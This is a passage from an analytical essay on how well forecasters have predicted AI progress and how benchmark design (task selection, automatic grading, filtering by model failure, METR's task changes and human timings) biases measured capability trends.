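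Respondents and non-respondents differed somewhat. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The lower response rate in Asia probably made the survey's forecast dates slightly too late, because respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when such machines would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey.

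This is decent evidence against a large participation bias, but Grace and colleagues knew the jobs and citation counts of the people who didn't respond, not their opinions about AI. A survey of AI researchers also can't detect the optimism that may have led people to enter the field.

Question wording changed the answers more than any of these filters is known to. Respondents who were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities at fixed years put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Someone quoting "what AI researchers expect" from this one survey can therefore choose between dates almost 70 years apart.

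### Fame after one success

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the available evidence will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to hunches predict them often, so when one happens, they are more likely to have predicted it.

Suppose 100 people forecast each year whether AI will have a breakthrough, and one year in ten brings one. Ninety of them are careful. They foresee 30% of the breakthroughs, and they wrongly predict one in 2% of ordinary years. The other ten are bold and predict a breakthrough every year. The careful forecasters are right 91% of the time and the bold ones 10% of the time. But newspapers only interview the people who predicted the latest breakthroughs:

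| Breakthroughs predicted in a row | Careful forecasters who managed it (average) | Bold forecasters who managed it | Average accuracy over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 90 | 10 | 83% |
| 1 | 27 | 10 | 69% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 10 | 46% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 10 | 26% |

In this example, forecasters with more impressive strings of successes are worse as a group, so a newspaper would do better to pick a forecaster at random.

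Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists, who forecast interest rates and inflation. According to Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall accuracy, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn came closest in the last period by predicting high inflation, after learning that a California manufacturer couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. These striking cases come from only three years of data, so they illustrate the argument better than they prove it, though two laboratory experiments pointed the same way. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's warning that forecasting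 awards could go to "a procession of cranks".

This problem arises even without cranks, whenever people judge forecasts only by what happened in extreme cases. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, μ, and noise. One forecaster knows μ and predicts it. An "extremist" also knows μ but always adds 2.5. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors are 1.35 and 1.16, so the extremist scores better. Lerch and colleagues point out that this reversal doesn't occur if cases are grouped by forecast instead of outcome. In practice, one can list everything a person predicted with confidence and count how much of it came true.

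The best-known case in AI is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* imagined the following years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post appeared. He later founded the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it. Part of the audience for *AI 2027* therefore came from his earlier success, while people who wrote equally confident scenarios in 2021 and got them wrong are largely forgotten.

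The argument about one lucky call applies only partly to a long scenario. Denrell exempts Nate Silver, who correctly predicted all fifty states in the 2012 presidential election, because Silver was precise about many outcomes and wasn't defying the consensus. Kokotajlo's post also made many separate claims, and it is harder to get many claims right by luck than one. But claims within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If models improve quickly, predictions about chatbots, coding and investment will all look good, so twenty correct predictions may amount to little more than one correct prediction about speed. A fairer test is to score forecasters on questions that somebody wrote down in advance, including the ones they got wrong.

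### How forecasts of test scores turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and biosecurity. Others were superforecasters, chosen for their excellent records on forecasting questions of all kinds rather than for fame or an interest in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI benchmarks and competitions, and on these both groups expected much slower progress than there was.

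| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The tournament also included questions about climate technology, and on these the forecasters instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

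The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both technologies, as we'd expect if optimists tend to enter a field. Their optimism made them less accurate about climate technology and more accurate about AI. So evidence that AI researchers are unusually optimistic, even if it were much better than the MIRI dataset, wouldn't show that they are wrong. Outsiders could instead be too pessimistic, as they were on these four questions.

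Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions involved quantities that change slowly. This result also gives some support to the straight-line extrapolations that AI assessors often use, at least over two or three years.

The organisers of a later survey recruited 421 people, mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, to forecast how AI would do in 2025. All the filters should have affected this group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the date from Grace and colleagues' survey. If selection for optimism makes short-range forecasts less accurate, it should have done so for this group's 2025 forecasts.

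| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, with human experts' reference score at 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

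These optimists were nearly right about two benchmarks, but predicted too little progress on two others and too much on one. Some had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while others used older figures. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a person's long-range optimism is little help in predicting how well they will forecast next year's scores.

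Forecasts for 2026 again underestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 and now works at METR, published a set of predictions in January. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Cotra's forecast for the 50% time horizon looked clearly too low by early March. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That forecast seemed wrong within months, when AI was proving dozens of new theorems, though Cotra found the question more ambiguous on a closer look. Superforecasters may have done no better. In early May they expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, according to gentic.news (2026), which relays a social media post. Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached that range before the end of May.

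AI's progress in mathematics also surprised the researchers in the 2023 survey. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove theorems worth publishing, which put the theorems in the 2040s or later. This milestone is harder to score than news reports suggest, because it requires AI to produce such theorems routinely and without human help. Many of the survey's other milestones are also hard to score, because Grace and colleagues asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced companies could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. If no company tries to make a robot that folds laundry, nobody can tell whether the forecast for it was right.

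Another dispute is over how soon AI will match the best human forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, recall that Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that several AI models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, a result that favours Cowen's forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison all date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. The institute also runs a recurring panel of experts and superforecasters, which it asked in early 2026 when AI would beat human forecasters. In *What Superforecasters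 Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters look more bullish than its full report did, an example of how a summary can leave out forecasters' caution.

These results are far from independent, so together they are weaker evidence that forecasters expect too little of AI than they appear to be. Nearly all of them come from 2022 to 2026 and depend on the same few families of models, so one burst of unexpectedly fast progress would make almost every forecast from that period too slow. The record is still strong evidence against the idea that optimists have been inflating short-range expectations of benchmark scores, but it is weaker evidence that forecasters will keep being too slow.

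### How forecasts of real-world effects turned out

Outside benchmarks, the errors have no consistent direction. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a somewhat outdated starting value, but even tripling the correct one, the upper end of the growth many forecasters assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

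*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, allows a more detailed test because many of its predictions were numerical. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Its valuation was predicted to reach $500 billion in June but did so in October. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year but rose to only 74.5%.

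This famous forecast by bold forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred, which fits the argument about fame, but the size of the miss depends on the grading. The 65% is an average over categories such as revenue and benchmarks. The median of the 15 individual predictions is higher, at 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. For METR's time horizon at 80% success, progress was at 104% of the pace implied by the team's model but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Either figure is defensible as a test of the team's reasoning, but the 66% compares progress with the forecast that readers saw in 2025.

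Outside graders differ even more widely. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, puts reality about one month behind the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) finds 27 of 53 predictions confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Of the other 26, it lists four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The predictions doing well therefore make up 51% of the total, but 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades another celebrated essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. With so many predictions undecided, a sympathetic grader and a hostile one could honestly reach opposite conclusions.

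Forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research are the hardest to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged progress on this measure to be behind schedule, mainly because it had revised its estimate of the starting point. METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, had come out after the scenario. In a comment on the grading, the project says that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. If so, the forecast may have been roughly right about the rate of increase but wrong about the initial level.

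By October, METR had estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, and judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz places this several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

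Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but this is less clear than it looks from those numbers. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra speed, it contributes a speedup of at least 1.5 times at the central estimate, but only about 1.15 times at the bottom of the range. The comparison with *AI 2027* is also rough, since a capability index doesn't measure the speed of research directly. Still, a forecast that looked too fast in February looked too slow eight months later, which is a good reason not to rely on any single grading.

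### Expecting the trend to bend

Forecasters often underestimate how far a trend will go because they assume it is about to level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon flatten, but the rates kept falling. The World Energy Outlook forecast year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth would probably slow, but the next model released was well above their curve.

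*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, similarly forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, made up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. It argued that the recent pace depended on companies rapidly increasing their spending on this training. In November METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months, so the slowdown has not happened yet, though the forecast covers another year.

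Competent people can make this mistake repeatedly because it is easy to slide from correctly believing that a trend will end to predicting that it will end next year. They know that no trend lasts forever, but not when a given trend will end. If a trend has a 10% chance of ending each year, it will more likely than not end within seven years (1 − 0.9⁷ is 52%), but a forecast that it will end next year has a 90% chance of being wrong.

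By the same arithmetic, even a forecaster with perfect judgement can produce a run of small misses on the low side. A forecaster who gives the average of what might happen has to allow for the 10% chance of a stall, and so forecasts slightly below the trend. That forecast will be too low in most years and much too high in the year the trend ends. The misses in the solar forecasts were too large and persistent to be explained this way, but a few months of AI forecasts aren't yet enough to tell bias from reasonable caution.

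The essay's examples are also a selection, since it describes its list as a hall of fame for failed predictions of this kind. The list omits people who correctly predicted that aircraft would stop getting faster, as well as the climate experts in the 2022 tournament, who made the opposite mistake of expecting growth that didn't come.

### Dates for human-level AI

The filters should matter most for long-range forecasts, because these depend most on personal judgement and nobody can check them for years, though we can observe how they change. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved one year earlier in the first six years and thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but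 researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for general AI also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. It does so only a little, because all of these forecasters had seen the same chatbots released.

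A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should have revised already. One jump of thirteen years isn't a sign of bias, since ChatGPT may have provided new evidence. Repeated moves towards earlier dates would suggest that people had been too slow to accept the evidence.

The revisions haven't all gone one way. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that automates coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *AI 2027 Tracker*. Of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Part of that shift may be an artefact. The new surveys kept every old task, even ones that AI could arguably do already, and a respondent in 2023 couldn't name a year before 2023.

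Revisions are also only opinions about earlier opinions, and few long-range forecasts are old enough to check. Some of those were badly wrong, such as Herbert Simon's prediction in 1965 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do. Simon, a founder of AI research, was the sort of optimist that the field attracts. Sarma and colleagues complain that AGI forecasting has too few resolved forecasts to tell whether forecasters are well calibrated, and good short-range scores don't make up for this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about the risks of the coming century.

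## Which tasks are put in the tests

Most of the forecasts that proved too cautious were about benchmark scores, while forecasts of revenue, public opinion and research speed missed in both directions. This may be because benchmarks concentrate on the work AI is learning fastest. Test makers can cover only a small part of what people do, and some of the features that make a task practical to test also make it easier for AI.

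### What makes a usable task

A useful test has to distinguish between the next few models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) was the original time-horizon paper. Nine months later, one of its main authors wrote in a note for METR that the team, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. The author added that this could cause selection bias, even though the team tries to make tasks equally fair to humans and models.

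A computer should also be able to grade the results, because METR needs roughly 1,000 runs to evaluate one model, too many for people to mark by hand. METR's tasks are self-contained, so that a contractor or a model can start without knowing the project. The tasks also have to be affordable, and Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do a task that long.

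| Filter | What it leaves out | Effect on the level | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just beyond current models | Work that models already do, and work far beyond them | Lowers scores at launch | Steep gains for a year or two, then saturation |
| Automatically gradable | Work that takes judgement to assess | Raises it | Raises it if gradable skills improve fastest |
| Self-contained | Work that depends on colleagues or on knowing a project | Raises it | Raises it if long tasks need more context than short ones |
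| Cheap to run | Long projects and costly experiments | Makes it uncertain for the best models | Can hide their latest gains |

Automatic grading can have a large effect on the measured level of capability. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of using an automatic check. ShellBench, a newer benchmark, draws on more than ten million real interactions with AI agents. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that about 10% of the attempts with the right result still broke a safety requirement, which a check of the result alone would have missed.

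The subject of the tasks matters even more. METR reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If time horizons double every seven months, that gap equals a lag of three to four years.

### When a filter changes the slope

A test can greatly overstate what AI can do and still show the right rate of progress. Let R be a model's horizon on real work, M its horizon on the test, and k the factor by which the test flatters it. Then M = kR, and

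log₂ M = log₂ R + log₂ k

If test tasks overstate the models' time horizon by a constant factor, the measured horizon is too long but its doubling time is still correct. Suppose the horizon on ordinary office work grows from 15 minutes to one hour in a year, which is one doubling every six months. If the tests overstate it by a factor of eight throughout, the measured horizon grows from two hours to eight, and the doubling time is still six months. But if the factor rises from 8 to 16 during the year, the measured horizon grows from two hours to 16. That is three doublings instead of two, so the measured doubling time is four months.

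The evidence on whether k is constant is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains despite their different levels, which suggests that k is roughly constant. However, Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. If it doesn't, k has been growing since about 2024, when AI companies began to release models trained to reason step by step.

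Even within software, the result depends on how difficulty is defined. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and METR's author doesn't know why. One would expect expensive jobs to take longer and models to fail at them more often.

### Questions kept because a model failed them

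Some test makers use a current model to choose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, excluded questions that leading models could already answer. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it can produce an apparent gain even when no model has improved.

Suppose a test maker writes 1,000 questions. The best current model has a 50% chance of getting each of 400 questions right and never gets the other 600 right, so its true score is 20%. The maker runs the model once and throws out every question it answers correctly. On average, this removes 200 questions and leaves 800, made up of 200 that the model happened to miss and 600 that it can't do. The model's recorded score on these 800 is 0%. But if somebody runs the same model again, it will get about 100 of the 800 right, or 12.5%, because it has a 50% chance on each of the 200 it happened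 to miss.

Now suppose two better models come out. The first gets the 400 easier questions right 75% of the time and the 600 harder ones 10% of the time. The second gets them right 90% and 30% of the time.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 800 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, from the filtering run | – | 0% |
| Old model, run again | 20% | 12.5% |
| First new model | 36% | 26% |
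| Second new model | 54% | 45% |

Measured from the recorded 0%, the first gain is 26 points, almost half of which comes from the filter. The next gain, 19 points, doesn't have this error because both new models took the finished test. The chart therefore shows progress slowing from 26 points to 19, although on the full set it sped up slightly, from 16 to 18.

The easiest remedy is to run the old model again on the finished test. A test maker can also keep only the questions that the model fails twice, which leaves 700 questions and cuts the rerun score to 7%.

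The filter also puts the model that the maker used at a disadvantage against other models. An equally good rival with different strengths might also get 400 questions right half the time, but with 200 of them among the 600 that the first model can't do. Both models would score 20% on the full set, but on the filtered set the rival would score about 19% and the first model 12.5%.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Lee starts from 13.4%, the best model's score when the test came out, rather than from zero. The rise to 44.7% by spring 2026 should therefore be mostly free of this error.

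### METR's change of tasks

In January 2026, METR changed its tasks and retested old models, which created a natural experiment. The models were the same, so any difference in their time horizons had to come from the tests.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks came from HCAST, METR's own collection of software tasks, and had passed quality checks too late for the original paper. Most of the tasks that METR removed or changed were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on.

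| Model | 50% horizon on the old tasks | 50% horizon on the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

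With a lower start and a higher end, the trend is steeper, and its doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The oldest and newest models in the table account for much of this change. They are 986 days apart, and over that period the horizon doubled every 172 days on the old tasks (5.7 doublings) and every 151 days on the new ones (6.5 doublings). The rest of the change comes from the models in between and from METR having retested only 14 of its 33 models.

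METR switched to different testing software at the same time, but this made little difference. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both calculations use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which strongly influence a line that starts in 2019. METR did not retest these models because doing so would have needed major changes to the program that runs them. The new estimates are lower for GPT-4 and higher for GPT-5, which makes the trend more curved without changing the slope of the fitted line much. METR did find the new trend slightly less straight.

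*METR time horizons now 10x year*, the post that forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, called the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI. That is fair if the new tasks represent software work better, and METR does consider them an improvement. But METR explains the change by saying that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

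The confidence intervals of the two doubling-time estimates overlap, at 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days. However, these intervals account for the effect of replacing every task, whereas METR kept 155 of the original 170. Replacing them all could have changed the estimate more.

### The people whose times set the scale

METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its new set and relied on estimates for the rest. In the old set, it had timings for 6 of 14. METR also reports a colleague's concern that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

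METR's figure for the period since 2024 is one doubling every 89 days, or nearly eight doublings by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If the estimates for long tasks were twice too high, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time would be roughly 102 days. If the estimates were too low, the true trend would be steeper than the published one. The error matters less over the whole chart, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length.

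METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six. METR records two hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task can take much longer. METR defends this by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out makes AI look less capable than it is, but the doubling time barely changed.

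ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that METR's public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and progress would look slower than it is.

In a critique published by Transformer, the writer Nathan Witkin thinks the timings are too poor to support any trend. METR recruited its 140 programmers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. The original chart used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task.

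The last objection is partly right. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for success and another for being fastest. On a task that takes people four hours on average, at $100 an hour, someone who finishes first in three hours earns $900 with both bonuses, while someone who succeeds in six hours but isn't the fastest earns $800. But a person who doesn't expect to be fastest would get only $500 for finishing in three hours, and so has a reason to take six.

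Slow timings would make tasks look longer and models more capable. METR says its times are probably too long, because contractors know less about the task than people who do such work every day. Recruiting skilled people through METR's network shortens the times, since the average programmer would be slower. But if everyone took 30% too long on every task, all horizons would be 30% too high and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change only if the percentage error differed between short and long tasks. Witkin's points about pay and recruitment give no reason to expect that, although three people per task is too few to rule it out.

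Witkin's objections to the tasks themselves are harder to answer. METR's researchers scored their tasks for "messiness", or how many features of real work they have, such as changing conditions or mistakes with serious consequences. No model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI does worse on messy ones. But a success rate depends on how long the tasks are as well as how messy, so the 30% figure doesn't by itself show how much messiness lowers success. It also doesn't show whether models improve more slowly on messy tasks, which is what matters for the trend.

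Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks in METR's test, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions. This could affect the slope, because a newer model may have memorised more solutions than an older one.

### Worn-out tests and their replacements

If public answers were a major cause of rising scores, benchmarks with public questions should saturate faster than private ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 text-based benchmarks and found no such difference, but only four were private, so the comparison could easily have missed one. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks and less common among those assembled by experts.

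Akhtar and colleagues judged 29 of the 60 to be saturated. They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error, SE, which measures how large a gap chance alone would typically produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = e^(−R²)

A saturation score near 1 means chance could explain the differences between the top models. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the top and fifth scores on a 400-question benchmark are 92% and 88%. The square root gives 20 effective questions, so the standard error is 9.5 points and saturation is 0.84, which they class as high. If all 400 questions counted, the standard error would be 2.1 points and saturation 0.03, which they class as low.

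The choice mattered in the study's data too. Counting every question in full left the order of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. The study is therefore a better guide to how benchmarks rank by saturation than to how many are saturated.

The sample is also selective. Akhtar and colleagues started from 190 benchmarks in AI companies' reports, kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, then added some others. A benchmark that stopped being useful within months might never have appeared in five reports.

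Replacing old tests with harder ones makes a long record hard to interpret. On MMLU, a broad exam in subjects from history to law, Lee gives the best scores as 43.9% in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that had not been trained on the answers could not score much above 93%. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU and switched to harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who follows only MMLU will see progress slow to a stop, while someone who always follows the newest test will see rapid gains every year, because people drop each test once its scores flatten.

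The newest test can show rapid gains even after progress has slowed. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year, and test makers aim one unit above the best current model. On a test with a slope of 2, like the invented ones used to explain the capability index, the best score rises from 12% to 50% in a year. Now suppose progress slows to half a unit a year. Test makers who want tasks that models can do within a year will aim only half a unit ahead. If they also choose tasks that are closer together in difficulty, which gives a slope of 4, the best score will again rise from 12% to 50% in a year. So how long a benchmark lasts depends partly on how well its makers predicted progress.

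Measuring tasks in human working time avoids this problem, as long as the set contains tasks that the best models can't do. METR's set was running out of them even after the January change. In the spring, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now labels estimates above 16 hours on those tasks as unreliable. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer, so a comparison with earlier horizons again can't separate the effect of better models from that of different tasks.

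### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that use AI agents can check benchmarks against the tasks their own staff give the agents. Naam compared horizons at 80% success and found that those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to selection, because tests that a computer can grade tend to contain clear-cut tasks rather than messy ones. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If so, k is growing, and benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as the level of capability.

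OpenAI's own figures suggest that the answer depends heavily on the 80% threshold. While its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46% between March and October, their rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the middle of these two ranges gives a rough estimate of the horizons:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
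|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% figures are less reliable because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation, but they are close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's own numbers. The curve was flatter in October, meaning agents had become much better at long tasks but probably still failed many short ones.

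One of the three reader objections listed in Naam's essay is that the capability index is not an ideal basis for the comparison. Naam converted each model's index score into a METR horizon instead of using one that METR had measured. For GPT-5, this kind of conversion gave a horizon about 30% too high. That error is far less than a factor of 33, but the conversion could be much less accurate for newer models.

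Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of Naam's largest ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the two companies' internal figures with the estimated frontier on 1 September. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each internal figure with an estimate for the same model.

The third objection, that some internal tasks are impossible, seems the most serious. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong. If nobody could do 10% of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a typical success curve (a β of 0.7), that would halve the 80% horizon. If 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80%, but considerably less of it at 50%.

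The two sets of horizons also measure human time differently. METR's two-hour task takes two hours for someone new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a task it rates at two hours might take a newcomer a day. Correcting for this would lengthen OpenAI's horizons and shrink the gap.

Even within one company, the success rate depends largely on which tasks are chosen. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If staff hand over more monitoring next year, the overall success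 rate will rise even if the models don't improve.

These objections weaken Naam's ratios, but they don't remove the gap. OpenAI itself found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on those in METR's original set. Whether the gap is growing is less certain, since OpenAI's figures cover only a few months and give different answers at 50% and 80%.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR has also begun to use tasks that its usual filters would exclude. In one of these tasks, agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and each run can cost up to $10,000. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The agents started from a version that was already highly optimised, so most of the easy improvements were gone.

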